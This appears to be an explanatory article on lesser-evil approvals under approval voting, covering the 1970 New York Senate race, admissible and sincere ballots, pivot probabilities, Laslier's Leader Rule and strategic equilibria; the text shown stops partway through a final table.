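# Lesser-evil voting under approval voting

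## What an approval ballot can and cannot say

Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they approve of, without ranking them, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Voters under any rule sometimes back a candidate they dislike to stop one they fear. Under approval voting, they do this by marking the disliked candidate as well as their favourite. The benefits and drawbacks of that extra mark take some care to work out. The usual example is a New York election held under a different rule.

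### The New York Senate race of 1970

In November 1970 James Buckley, a Conservative, won a United States Senate seat in New York with 39 percent of the vote. Richard Ottinger, the Democrat, took 37 percent, and Charles Goodell, the sitting Republican senator, took 24 percent. New York used plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Ottinger and Goodell, who had 61 percent between them, were both liberals, and Buckley called them "carbon copies" of each other in a television debate that Fitchette covered for Gannett News Service.

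A *Daily News* poll in late October had already shown the split, with Buckley at 37 percent, Ottinger at 30 and Goodell at 24, and Goodell said on statewide television that he would not withdraw in Ottinger's favour, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Goodell Remains in Race* (1970). The day after the election, a group of voters sued, arguing that the Seventeenth Amendment's phrase "elected by the people" meant a senator must have a majority. In *Phillips v. Rockefeller* (1971), the Second Circuit appeals court found no such requirement, and Buckley kept his seat.

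Robert Weber, then a graduate student at Cornell, sought to change the voting rule instead. He had supported losing candidates in the Senate race and in a 1971 mayoral election in Ithaca, where the Democrat won with 29.1 percent of the vote to the Republican's 28.9 and three independents shared the rest. Weber recalls in *Approval Voting* that these two results prompted him to propose approval voting and its name.

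Brams and Fishburn (1978), in an article also titled *Approval Voting*, opened with the Senate race. They expected that a number of Goodell and Ottinger voters would have marked both names to keep Buckley out. They reported William Stratmann's estimate that Goodell, who came third in the actual election, would have won with about 59 percent, compared with about 55 percent each for Buckley and Ottinger.

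The approval percentages for that race are a weakly supported estimate. Nobody cast an approval ballot, and the percentages come from a personal letter that Stratmann sent to Brams in September 1977, drawing on work he had published three years before. They add up to 169, so if nobody marked all three names, about seven voters in ten must have marked two. A four-point lead is small compared with an assumption that large. The official result alone supports a more modest claim. Ottinger lost to Buckley by two points, so if only Goodell's voters had added second marks, Ottinger would have passed Buckley once his gain exceeded Buckley's by a little over one-twelfth of Goodell's voters.

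### One voter and two usable ballots

A Goodell supporter might have disliked Ottinger and dreaded Buckley. In general terms, such a voter has a favourite, A, a lesser evil, B, and a greater evil, C. The voter prefers A to B and B to C, but dislikes B. If the voter approves B in order to stop C, that is a lesser-evil approval.

A ballot with three candidates can be filled in eight ways, but most are useless to this voter. The voter can't gain by marking C, the last choice, or by leaving out A, the favorite. Marking everybody has the same effect as marking nobody. Brams and Fishburn call a ballot admissible if no other ballot does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. They prove that an approval ballot is admissible if and only if it includes all of the voter's most-preferred candidates and none of the least-preferred. This leaves the voter with {A}, called a bullet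 vote because it marks only one candidate, and {A, B}.

Both ballots are also sincere as Brams and Fishburn define the term, meaning that a voter who approves a candidate also approves everyone they prefer to that candidate. With four candidates, a voter can sometimes do best by marking their first and third choices and skipping the second, which is admissible but not sincere. This cannot happen with three candidates, so the voter only has to decide whether to mark B.

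Weber points out that marking both A and B changes the gaps between the candidates exactly as one vote against C would, so the voter is in effect choosing between a vote for A and a vote against C. Many elections in the former Soviet Union nominally worked this way. Voters could only cross names off a list, which Weber treats as equivalent to approval voting.

Since only the gaps between totals decide who wins, it helps to compare the candidates two at a time and see how much each ballot changes the gap between them.

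| Contest | Ballot {A} | Ballot {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | One vote for A | No effect |
| B against C | No effect | One vote for B |
| A against C | One vote for A | One vote for A |

The bullet vote gives the voter a full say between A and B and none between B and C. Approving B too reverses this. Either way the voter has a full say between A and C, so approving B does not weaken A against C, the candidate the voter fears most.

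No other way of marking the ballot gets round the trade. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the votes that the ballot gives to A, B and C, each of them either 0 or 1. The ballot's weight in A against B is *a* − *b*, and its weight in B against C is *b* − *c*. Add them and *b* drops out:

(*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) = *a* − *c*

A ballot's weight for A over B plus its weight for B over C equals its weight for A over C, which is its mark for A minus its mark for C. Marks run from 0 to 1, so this total cannot exceed one, and a full vote in both contests would need two. A three-level ballot allows a half mark for B, but that only divides the single vote between the two contests. A ranked ballot can carry full weight in both if officials count it by one-to-one comparisons.

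The trouble arises because the voter has three levels of opinion and only two kinds of mark. Someone who liked A and B equally would approve both and give up nothing, and someone who thought B and C equally bad would approve only A. Both voters have dichotomous preferences, meaning that they sort the candidates into two groups and are indifferent within each. Brams and Fishburn prove that such a voter has exactly one admissible approval ballot. Much of the early enthusiasm for approval voting rested on this case. Brams and Fishburn thought it reasonable to expect that, in a small field, many voters would distinguish no more than two or three levels. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, called dichotomous preferences "a contrived and empirically unlikely assumption", and argued that having several sincere ballots to choose from "almost begs voters to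 behave strategically". However common dichotomous preferences are, a voter with a lesser evil and a greater evil has three levels by definition, so the guarantee of a single admissible ballot does not apply.

### Two complaints about the extra mark

A voter can object to having approved B on expressive grounds, if they use the vote to state an opinion, or on instrumental grounds, if they care about its effect on who wins. People arguing about approval voting often conflate these two objections.

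The expressive complaint is that the mark misstates what the voter thinks of B. The wording on the ballot makes this worse. According to FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting*, which reproduces a 2022 ballot from Fargo, North Dakota, instructions read something like "vote for all the names you approve of". (FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, so it is not a neutral source.) Anyone reading the totals will naturally treat B's marks as endorsements and cannot tell which ones were grudging.

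This reflects a difference between two kinds of information, rankings and approvals. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, observe that the two are related but that nobody can derive one from the other. The voter in the example thinks that B is better than C and also that B is unacceptable. An approval ballot lets the voter draw only one line, between approved and unapproved candidates. The voter can draw it below B, which records the preference for B over C but not the disapproval of B, or above B, which records the disapproval but makes B and C look equally bad.

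It is hard to measure how far this can distort the totals, but Brams and Fishburn report an exercise that gives some idea. D. R. Kiewiet, a Yale political scientist, estimated how voters might have filled in approval ballots in the 1968 presidential election. He used a survey taken just after the election, in which respondents had rated Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey and George Wallace on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". When he assigned approvals mainly by how warmly people felt, Nixon received 69.8 percent, Humphrey 60.8 and Wallace 21.3. He then assumed that everyone regarded Wallace as a sure loser, so that Nixon and Humphrey supporters would refuse to approve each other's candidate, and every Wallace supporter would approve whichever of the two they rated higher, however low the rating. Nixon fell to 53.4 percent and Humphrey to 46.6, while Wallace remained at 21.3. Nixon's approval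 differed by 16 points between the two calculations, although both used the same ratings. Even his lower total would have included some lesser-evil approvals from people who strongly disliked him. Both sets of figures depend on Kiewiet's assumptions about how voters turn feelings into approvals, so they show what could happen but aren't evidence of what voters would have done.

The instrumental complaint is that approving a second candidate can make a voter's favorite lose. If A and B turn out to be the leading candidates, a voter who prefers A but marked both has no say between them, and B may win as a result. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011) treats this as the decisive flaw. It calls the missing property "later-no-harm", the requirement that supporting another candidate should never hurt one's first choice.

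FairVote's example has ten voters. Seven prefer Jill, three prefer Jack, and Harry is nobody's favourite. Five of Jill's supporters can tolerate Jack and dislike Harry, so they approve Jill and Jack. All three of Jack's supporters could tolerate Jill too, but they know she is his main rival, so they cast bullet votes, approving only Jack. Jack wins with eight approvals to Jill's seven.

The arithmetic is right. The five lost out because they approved Jack to stop Harry, who received no approvals, and so gave up their say in the only close contest. If Harry had been a serious threat, the same five approvals might have kept him out. The example therefore shows that a defensive approval can be a mistake when the danger is imaginary, but it does not show that the rule is unworkable, as FairVote concludes. Drutman's argument in *Why RCV beats approval voting* has a similar gap. He holds that voters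 with genuine preferences will want to do everything for their favourite, "which means only voting for that person". That follows for voters who care only about A winning, but voters who dread C also have a genuine preference between B and C, and approving only A does nothing to help B beat C.

Candidates face the same difficulty. Smith and Smith describe the "Burr dilemma", a term from the political scientist Jack Nagel, in which two candidates draw on the same group of voters. Each gets the most votes if everyone in the group approves both, so each has reason to ask for shared support, but ballots that approve both cannot separate them. Goodell and Ottinger would have been in this position under approval voting in 1970. On Stratmann's figures, an Ottinger supporter who also approved Goodell only to stop Buckley would have helped Goodell beat Ottinger.

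A lesser-evil approval always misstates the voter's opinion of B, but it can lead to a worse outcome for the voter only if the race between A and B is close. When A has no hope of winning, only the expressive complaint remains, and a voter who does not care how the totals look loses nothing by approving B.

Under approval voting, a voter can use a disliked candidate, B, to block a worse one, C. The ballot {A, B} counts fully against C in both of the contests C has to win, which is as much as any approval ballot can do. A bullet vote for A also counts fully against C where A is the main rival. But approving B to block C adds a vote to B's total, and the ballot no longer favors A over B. Whether the block is worth these drawbacks depends partly on the pivot probabilities, the chances that a single vote decides between two given candidates.

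### The price under plurality voting

Plurality voting gives the same voter worse options. The admissible ballots are {A} and {B}, because the rule does not permit {A, B}. The voter can therefore help B only by not voting for A.

In the table, a plurality vote for B counts as one vote for B against C, just as the approval ballot {A, B} does, but it serves this voter worse in the other two contests. Between A and B, it counts as a vote for B, while the approval ballot favors neither. Between A and C, it gives A no vote, while the approval ballot gives A a full one. This is why Brams and Fishburn can prove that under approval voting, adding A to a ballot for B alone is always at least as good for this voter and sometimes better. A ballot for B alone is therefore never this voter's best under approval voting, though it can be under plurality voting.

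FairVote would describe both voters as "compromising", its word for insincerely expressing a higher preference for a candidate to improve that candidate's chances. According to FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods*, approval voting resists spoilers (minor candidates who draw votes from a similar front-runner and so cause the front-runner's defeat) better than plurality voting does, but only if voters know who the front-runners are, there are just two of them, and voters are comfortable "insincerely" giving a front-runner the same score as their real favourite. The first two conditions are practical and can fail. The third depends on what counts as insincere. By Brams and Fishburn's definition, the ballot {A, B} is sincere because it places nobody above a candidate the voter likes better. FairVote counts it as insincere because it conceals the voter's preference between A and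 B. Both descriptions are accurate as far as they go, but the approval voter only hides a preference for A over B, while the plurality voter who switches to B reverses it.

The difference can be large for a voter's favourite candidate. *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* describes Israel's 1999 contest for prime minister, in which some voters liked Yitzhak Mordechai best, had Ehud Barak as their second choice and wanted above all to be rid of Benjamin Netanyahu. In its account, more and more of them moved to Barak as it became clear that Mordechai could not win and Barak might, and Mordechai's support drained away at the end of the campaign. With approval ballots, those voters could have marked Barak without lowering Mordechai's total.

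## When one strategic voter should approve the lesser evil

Suppose the other voters have given A and B 100 approvals each and C only 10. Someone who ranks A first, B second and C last should approve only A, which breaks the tie in A's favour. Approving B as well would leave A and B tied. Now suppose A has 10 approvals while B and C have 100 each. The same person should approve both A and B, because approving A alone would leave the result between B and C to the tie-break. Both cases come from *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger eigentaylor. The voter's opinions are the same in both cases, but the tie that the vote can break is different, and a real voter has to guess which tie that will be before the count.

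### What the ranking alone can settle

Brams and Fishburn worked out which ballots a voter can rule out without guessing how others will vote. A ballot is admissible if no other ballot dominates it, and their test for dominance uses only the voter's ranking of the candidates. One ballot dominates another if the candidates approved only on the first form an unbroken run from the top of the ranking and those approved only on the second form an unbroken run from the bottom. Either group may be empty, but neither may contain every candidate.

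For a voter who ranks A first, B second and C third, the test rules out every ballot except {A} and {A, B}. The only difference between them is approval of B. Because B is neither the voter's first choice nor last, neither ballot dominates the other, and the voter needs more than the ranking to choose between them.

The same reasoning applies to larger fields. An admissible ballot may include or leave out any candidate between the voter's favourites and last choices, so each in-between candidate doubles the number of admissible ballots. A voter with no in-between candidates has one admissible ballot, a voter with one has two, and a voter with two has four. Only voters with dichotomous preferences have no in-between candidates, so only they have a single admissible ballot. Brams and Fishburn call a voting system strategyproof for a voter with a single admissible ballot, because no information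 about other voters could give that voter a reason to change ballots.

Approval voting can leave a voter with fewer options than plurality voting. Brams and Fishburn counted the admissible ballots for each type of ranking over four candidates. A voter with one favourite, one last choice and two equally middling candidates has four admissible ballots under approval voting and three under plurality. A voter who likes three candidates equally and rejects the fourth also has three under plurality, but only one under approval voting.

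With three levels of preference, every admissible ballot is also sincere. A voter who marks a middle-level candidate prefers only the favourites to that candidate, and an admissible ballot already includes all the favourites. Brams and Fishburn prove that, among systems in which voters mark names on a single ballot without ranking them, only approval voting guarantees this for every three-level ranking. With four or more levels, none of these systems can guarantee it.

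### Skipping the second choice

The failure at four levels matters here because the insincere ballot can be a lesser-evil approval. In Brams and Fishburn's example, a voter ranks four candidates in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. Everyone else has dichotomous preferences. Some like *a* and *b* equally and reject *c* and *d*, and the rest do the opposite. Their votes therefore leave *a* tied with *b* and *c* tied with *d*. The voter expects one pair to finish more than one vote ahead of the other but does not know which.

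| Ballot | If *a* and *b* are ahead | If *c* and *d* are ahead |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | *a* wins | *c* and *d* tie |
| {*a*, *b*} | *a* and *b* tie | *c* and *d* tie |
| {*a*, *c*} | *a* wins | *c* wins |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | *a* and *b* tie | *c* wins |

Only {*a*, *c*} gives the best available result in both columns. Approving *c* keeps *d*, whom the voter fears most, from winning. Approving *b* could only prevent *a* from winning, because *b* can win only when *a* could have won instead.

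The sincere ballot {*a*} does just as well as the insincere one in the first column, and {*a*, *b*, *c*} does just as well in the second. The voter needs the insincere ballot only because no sincere ballot does as well in both. The main theorem of Endriss's *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* implies that if a voter knows exactly how everyone else has voted, treats a tie as a fair lottery and judges it by its average value, some sincere ballot always does at least as well as any other ballot.

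The guarantee can fail for voters with other attitudes to ties. In Endriss's counterexample, the voter's first to fourth choices have 9, 10, 9 and 10 approvals. Approving the first and third produces a four-way tie that no sincere ballot can produce, so this ballot is worth casting only for a voter who prefers that tie to every other available outcome. One sincere ballot elects the second choice outright, and another produces a three-way tie among all but the third. A voter who values a tie at the average of a fair lottery over the tied candidates would never prefer the four-way tie to both of these outcomes.

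Weber reaches the same insincere ballot with a different example. He supposes a voter who believes that any close race will be either between the first and second choices or between the third and fourth, with equal probability. He points out that this belief is peculiar, since the second choice can be in a close race with the first but never the fourth, and the third with the fourth but never the first. Weber offers a more ordinary assumption, that a candidate who is twice as likely as another to be in contention with one rival is also twice as likely to be in contention with any other. A voter who believes this never gains by skipping a candidate and only has to decide how far down the ranking to approve.

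### How likely the tie with C must be

With three candidates, the voter must decide whether to add B. The usual framework for this kind of choice comes from Myerson and Weber's *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (1993), in which voters act on their preferences and on how likely they think each pair of candidates is to be in contention for first place. The utilities *u*(A), *u*(B) and *u*(C) represent these preferences as numbers for how good each candidate's victory would be, and *p*(AB) and *p*(BC) are the pivot probabilities of the two contests that involve B.

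An extra vote for B can change the result only if B is in a near-tie for first place. If the near-tie is with A, the extra vote may elect B instead of A, and the voter loses *u*(A) − *u*(B). If it is with C, the extra vote may elect B instead of C, and the voter gains *u*(B) − *u*(C). A near-tie between A and C does not enter the calculation, because the voter has marked A and left off C either way. Leaving aside three-way ties, which are much rarer, the voter should approve B when

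*p*(BC) × [*u*(B) − *u*(C)] > *p*(AB) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]

Suppose a voter's utilities are 10 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. Approving B gains the voter 3 if it makes B win instead of C, and loses 7 if it makes B win instead of A. It therefore raises the voter's expected utility only if 3 × *p*(BC) is greater than 7 × *p*(AB), which means a decisive tie between B and C must be more than 7/3 times as likely as one between A and B.

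Approving B may not be worthwhile even when a close race between B and C is more likely than one between A and B. Suppose that, if a close race happens, the voter gives a 40 percent chance that it will be between B and C, 20 percent between A and B, and 40 percent between A and C. The race between B and C is twice as likely as the race between A and B, but approving B has an expected gain of 1.2 and an expected loss of 1.4, so the voter should leave B off. If the chances were 70, 10 and 20 percent in the same order, the expected gain would be 2.1 and the expected loss 0.7, so the voter should approve B.

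These are percentages of close races, which are very rare in a large electorate. Their rarity does not affect whether the voter should approve the lesser evil, because it shrinks both sides of the inequality by the same factor, but it may affect whether the voter turns out.

The required ratio depends on where B falls between A and C. The ratios below are for A at 10 and C at 0.

| Utility of B | How many times likelier B against C must be than A against B |
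|---|---|
| 8 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7/3 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 19 |

A voter who finds B almost as bad as C gains little by helping B beat C, so approving B is worth the risk to A only if a tie between B and C is much more likely than a tie between A and B. A voter who fears C more has more reason to approve B. If C's utility fell from 0 to −10, with A still at 10 and B at 3, the gain from electing B instead of C would rise from 3 to 13. The tie between B and C would then need to be only a little more than half as likely as the tie between A and B.

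Only the gaps between the candidates' utilities matter, not how much the voter dislikes B in absolute terms. Utilities of 110, 103 and 100 give the same answer as 10, 3 and 0. Someone who is content with all three candidates and someone who despises all three should vote alike if their gaps are in the same proportion. Finding B unacceptable makes the approval feel false, but it should not enter a calculation about who wins.

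Weber also considers a voter who has no idea how the others will vote and treats every close race as equally likely. The ratio is then 1, so the voter should approve B only if B is better than halfway between C and A. Weber's general rule for such a voter is to approve every candidate whose utility is above the average. With utilities of 10, 3 and 0, the average is 4⅓, so B falls below it. This voter should approve B only with a poll or other evidence that a close race is likely to be between B and C.

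Weber's example of a three-candidate race with polls shows how the same pressures can lead a voter to help the worst candidate under another rule. His voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for the first, second and third candidates, and thinks that a close race has a 70 percent chance of being between the first and second, 20 percent between the first and third, and 10 percent between the second and third. Under approval voting, the voter should mark only the first, which leaves the voter with no say between the second and third. Under Borda's rule, which gives two points to one candidate, one to another and none to the last, the voter should give the single point to the third candidate in order to hurt the second. Approval voting never gives the voter a reason to help the third candidate.

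### The Leader Rule

Few people think about pivot probabilities when they vote. Laslier argued in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (2006) that they don't need to, because it is enough to know which candidates are likely to finish first and second. The voter should approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner, plus the expected winner if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up, and nobody else. Laslier named this method the leader rule and later published the argument in *The Leader Rule* (2009). According to eigentaylor's *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, Rob LeGrand arrived at the same rule independently in 2002.

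The rule follows from how likely different ties are. Laslier assumes that each approval has a small chance of going unrecorded, regardless of who cast it or for whom. He calls this the "Florida tremble", after the disputed count in the 2000 presidential election. In a large electorate these losses nearly even out, so the expected winner almost always wins. A tie for first place requires an unusual run of errors, and some ties require a far more unusual run than others.

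The argument depends on the size of the electorate. When ties become exponentially rarer as the electorate grows, small differences in their relative likelihood become huge. If one tie is ten times as likely as another in one electorate, it will be about 100 times as likely in an electorate twice the size and about 1,000 times as likely in one three times the size. Once the ratio is large enough, the exact utilities no longer matter. A ratio of 1,000 to one exceeds both the 7/3 that the voter in the example needs and the 19 needed by someone who thinks B is nearly as bad as C.

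Under Laslier's lemma about ties, the most likely tie for first place is between the leader and the runner-up, and any other candidate's most likely tie is also with the leader. The voter can then consider the ties from most to least likely, ruling out possible ballots at each step.

Suppose C leads, A is second and B is third. The most likely tie is between C and A, so the voter keeps only the ballots that include A and leave out C. This leaves {A} and {A, B} out of the eight possible ballots. The most likely tie involving B is with C, and the voter prefers B to C, so the voter chooses {A, B}. Laslier compares this procedure to Amos Tversky's psychological theory that people choose by eliminating options one step at a time instead of weighing everything at once.

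The same steps give a ballot for each of the six possible orders.

| Leader | Runner-up | Third | Best ballot | B's likeliest tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | {A} | With A |
| A | C | B | {A} | With A |
| B | A | C | {A} | With A |
| B | C | A | {A, B} | With C |
| C | A | B | {A, B} | With C |
| C | B | A | {A, B} | With C |

The voter approves B in three of the six cases. Two of these are the familiar lesser-evil situation, in which A has no chance of winning and the contest is between B and C.

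The other is the case just worked through, where C leads and A is the main challenger. Voters who favour A should also approve B here, even though A has a real chance of winning. Approving B doesn't weaken their vote for A against C, and if B does come into contention, it will probably be against C. Bullet voting for a favourite who can win is right only when the favourite leads or the favourite's main rival is B.

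In eigentaylor's account of the 2000 election, which sets aside the Electoral College, a voter who ranked Ralph Nader first, Al Gore second and George W. Bush third should have approved Nader and Gore whether Gore or Bush was leading. A voter who ranked Gore first, Nader second and Bush third should have approved only Gore if Gore was leading, but both Gore and Nader if Bush was.

Also approving Gore could have mattered a great deal for Nader's supporters. Laslier notes that Bush's certified margin in Florida was 537 votes and that 97,421 people there voted for Nader. It hardly mattered whether Gore's supporters also approved Nader, because he was never close to winning. As eigentaylor says, they could have approved him or not as they pleased.

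### Getting the leader wrong

The rule depends on which two candidates the voter expects to lead and in what order, but mistaking the order matters only when the top two are A and C. The best ballot is then {A, B} if C is ahead and {A} if A is ahead. If the top two are A and B, the best ballot is {A}, and if they are B and C, it is {A, B}.

Mistaking *who* the top two are is more serious. A voter who expects B against C and approves both A and B has no say if the close contest turns out to be A against B, as happened to Jill's supporters in FairVote's example. A voter who makes the opposite mistake bullet votes for A, believing A is a contender, and has no say between B and C. In eigentaylor's terms, both ballots are "passively inefficient", since they have no effect on the deciding contest but don't help the worse candidate in it.

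The rule's advice is also less secure when the voter expects B to come third. B can tie for first with either A or C only if both of them fall to about B's level. If A and C are running close together, the voter has little reason to think that one of these ties is vastly more likely than the other, so the utility condition applies again. If the chances are roughly equal and the voter rates B at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, the voter should leave B off under that condition. The rule and the utility condition can therefore disagree when C is only just ahead of A, though with B some way behind, approving B is unlikely to affect who wins.

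An early version of Laslier's paper approximated the vote totals with a normal distribution. He withdrew that derivation because the approximation breaks down for very rare events, and his whole argument consists of comparing the probabilities of such events.

In *Heuristic Voting as Ordinal Dominance Strategies* (2018), Lev, Meir and colleagues justify the rule without using probabilities. They doubt that people can estimate probabilities or act on them, so they consider only which ties a voter finds more plausible than others. Their voter treats a tie between the leader and the runner-up as the most plausible, followed by ties between the leader and any other candidate, and disregards all other ties.

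Lev and colleagues prove that under these beliefs the Leader Rule's ballot beats every other. Any ballot that treats the top two candidates differently from the rule does worse in the most plausible tie, and any ballot that differs only over another candidate does worse in a tie between that candidate and the leader. Assuming these beliefs makes the rule easier to follow, but Laslier set out to derive them. A voter who thinks a tie between B and the runner-up is as plausible as one between B and the leader has no reason to accept the rule.

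### Is the approval honest?

Niemi complained in 1984 that approval voting leaves voters to make this choice at all, "driving the voter away from honest behavior" (quoted by Laslier). Niemi also pointed out an irony. Under a certain condition, approval voting may always elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others one-to-one, but only if voters sometimes vote for candidates they disapprove of.

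Brams and Fishburn replied in 1985, and Niemi answered them the same year in *Reply to Brams and Fishburn*. Laslier thought the exchange suffered because there were too few results about how strategic voters would behave under approval voting.

Brams and Fishburn had already argued in 1978 that the choice among sincere ballots is an advantage, because it lets voters "tune their preferences more finely" and forces them into insincere votes less often. They added that if a candidate sincere voters approved wins, those voters can be certain that no other admissible ballot would have elected someone they liked better.

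That promise is too strong. In this section's first case, A and B have 100 approvals each. If the voter approves both and the tie-break elects B, a bullet vote would have elected A. A sincere ballot guarantees that the voter has supported everyone they prefer to the winner, but supporting the winner as well may still have been a mistake.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "sincere". Endriss, in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, accepts Brams and Fishburn's definition, under which {A, B} always counts as sincere, but grants Niemi's point that it gives no clear instruction to a voter who simply wants to be honest. Under a ranked system, an honest voter can report the whole ranking. An approval ballot can't express a full ranking, since four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways but there are only 16 ways to mark them.

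Weber uses "sincere" differently, for voters who go by their own preferences and ignore how others will vote. By his standard, the voter with utilities of 10, 3 and 0 votes sincerely by marking only A, and approves B only as a strategic response to the state of the race. But a voter who also disliked B and put B at 6 on the same scale would vote sincerely by approving B, since 6 is above the average of 10, 6 and 0. Whether a lesser-evil approval is sincere in Weber's sense therefore depends on how bad the voter thinks C is, as well as on what the voter thinks of B.

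Lehtinen's *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* shows the same disagreement between the two sides. Supporters have claimed that approval voting makes strategic voting unnecessary because ballots that skip a candidate are extremely rare. This is true only if strategic voting means skipping someone. A voter who checks the polls before deciding whether to mark B is plainly being strategic, even though they never skip anyone.

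Strategic voters need not approve more candidates. In *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, Merrill and Nagel (1987) distinguished five forms of sincere and insincere approval voting, with particular attention to elections held in several stages. They found that most strategic approval voting shortens the list of approved candidates, sometimes to a single name, whereas a lesser-evil approval lengthens it. A voter who would otherwise approve B may drop B for strategic reasons, while another may add B, and the ballots do not show which voters have done either.

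In the 2026 essay, eigentaylor defends the lesser-evil approval as sincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense and regards the choice between the two ballots as "a feature, not a bug". Two people may both rank A, B, C, but one may see B as an acceptable backup while the other sees B as a lesser evil to approve only if necessary. Their ranked ballots would be identical, but under approval voting the first can mark A and B and the second can mark only A.

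Approval ballots distinguish a voter who sees B as a backup from one who sees B as the lesser evil only when the second voter can safely leave B unapproved. If C is a threat and the second voter approves B to stop C, both voters cast the ballot {A, B}, and nobody can tell from the ballots which voter is which.

For voters who find this tiring, eigentaylor suggests caring only that some acceptable candidate wins, not which one. A voter with that goal has only two levels of preference, and so only one admissible ballot. Cohen rejects this kind of reasoning in *Approval Voting Is A Bad Idea*, arguing that a yes-or-no ballot does not make people's preferences yes-or-no. A voter who dislikes two candidates can still consider one the lesser evil, and will want a say between them.

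The suggestion is also of limited use to a voter who dislikes B and fears C. If the goal is "anyone but C", the voter approves A and B, and if it is "only A will do", the voter approves only A. To choose between those goals, the voter still has to judge whether B is more likely to end up in a close race with A or with C.

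## What happens when many voters reason strategically

A voter who follows the Leader Rule treats everyone else's ballots as fixed. When a whole electorate follows it, each poll changes how people plan to vote, which changes the next poll. The polls may or may not stabilize.

In a hypothetical electorate, 35 percent of voters rank A first, B second and C third, 20 percent rank B, A, C, and 45 percent rank C, B, A. C has the largest camp, but the other 55 percent rank C last. B has the fewest first choices but is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 65 to 35 and C by 55 to 45.

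Suppose everyone expects B to come first and C second. Under the Leader Rule, A's supporters approve A and B, and B's and C's supporters approve only their favourites.

| Camp | Ballot | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (A, B, C) | {A, B} | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 20% (B, A, C) | {B} | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 45% (C, B, A) | {C} | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | | 35 | 55 | 45 |

B comes first and C second, as everyone expected, so nobody has a reason to change their ballot and the result is an equilibrium. If A's supporters dislike B, 35 of B's 55 points are lesser-evil approvals. If A's supporters bullet vote instead, A still has 35 points, but B drops to 20 and C wins with 45.

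### What the totals measure

Laslier proved a theorem about equilibria of this kind for any number of candidates. He assumes a large electorate in which nobody is indifferent between two candidates, voters care only about who wins, and everyone has the same expectations about the scores. He also assumes a clear leader and a clear runner-up. In any such equilibrium, the leader's score is the share of voters who prefer the leader to the runner-up. Every other candidate's score is the share who prefer that candidate to the leader.

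The theorem follows directly from the Leader Rule because voters make the theorem's comparisons when they fill in their ballots. It matches the example, in which 55 percent prefer B to C, 45 percent prefer C to B, and 35 percent prefer A to B.

The totals therefore measure how candidates compare with one or two rivals, not how much voters like them. B would get 55 points whether A's supporters thought B nearly as good as A or barely better than C. The totals also don't reliably show which losing candidate voters prefer. A finishes ten points behind C, although 55 percent of voters prefer A to C, because both scores come from comparisons with B. B's supporters might be quite happy with A, but they don't approve A because they prefer B, the leader.

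Laslier's theorem also implies that the winner of a tie-free equilibrium is always the Condorcet winner. Each voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so the two candidates' scores add up to 100 percent, with the leader above half and the runner-up below. All the other candidates score lower than the runner-up. The score of every candidate behind the leader is the share of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader, so none of them could beat the leader head-to-head.

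Laslier also proves a converse. If there is a Condorcet winner, and one opponent would do better against that candidate than any other opponent would, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it elects the Condorcet winner. In the example, the Condorcet winner is B, who wins only because people who dislike B vote for B. Niemi noticed this irony in 1984, and Laslier's theorem makes it precise.

### Electorates without a Condorcet winner

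An electorate without a Condorcet winner has no tie-free equilibrium, because only a Condorcet winner can win one. Whichever candidate leads the polls, a majority prefers another candidate and has reason to approve that candidate.

*Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (Kloeckner, 2022) studies what happens when all voters adjust their ballots after each poll. One example has 33 voters and three candidates, here called X, Y and Z. Ten voters rank X, Y, Z, eleven rank Y, Z, X, and twelve rank Z, X, Y. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If everyone names only their favourite in the first poll and then follows the Leader Rule, the polls run as follows.

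| Poll | X | Y | Z | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Z |
| 2 | 10 | 21 | 12 | Y |
| 3 | 22 | 21 | 12 | X |
| 4 | 22 | 11 | 23 | Z |
| 5 | 10 | 21 | 23 | Z |

The sixth poll is the same as the second, so the sequence of leaders repeats, even though no voter changes their mind about any candidate. Laslier concludes that approval voting does not solve the Condorcet paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

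### Many possible winners from the same rankings

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the result depends on how much voters know and how well they use that knowledge. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, where no single voter could do better by changing their ballot. This is a very weak test in a large election. If 1,000 people vote in the three-camp electorate and A's supporters bullet vote, C wins with 450 votes to A's 350 and B's 200. No single voter can change that result, so it is a Nash equilibrium, even though 550 voters rank C last.

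Stricter definitions of equilibrium do not fully solve the problem. Laslier reports that he, Francesco De Sinopoli and Bhaskar Dutta studied approval elections under much more demanding ones and still found equilibria that did not elect the Condorcet winner, and others in which voters cast insincere ballots. These counterexamples do not apply to Laslier's own theorem because his "Florida tremble" gives every ballot some chance of affecting the result.

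In *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, Brams and Sanver (2005) asked which candidates could win if voters could cast any sincere ballot except one that approves everyone. For each candidate, they find the sincere ballots that help that candidate most. Voters who rank the candidate last approve only their favourite, and all other voters approve the candidate and everyone they like better. If the candidate still does not come first, no set of sincere ballots can elect them.

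All three candidates pass this test in the three-camp electorate.

| Candidate helped | A's camp | B's camp | C's camp | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A, B} | {C} | 55 | 20 | 45 |
| B | {A, B} | {B} | {B, C} | 35 | 100 | 45 |
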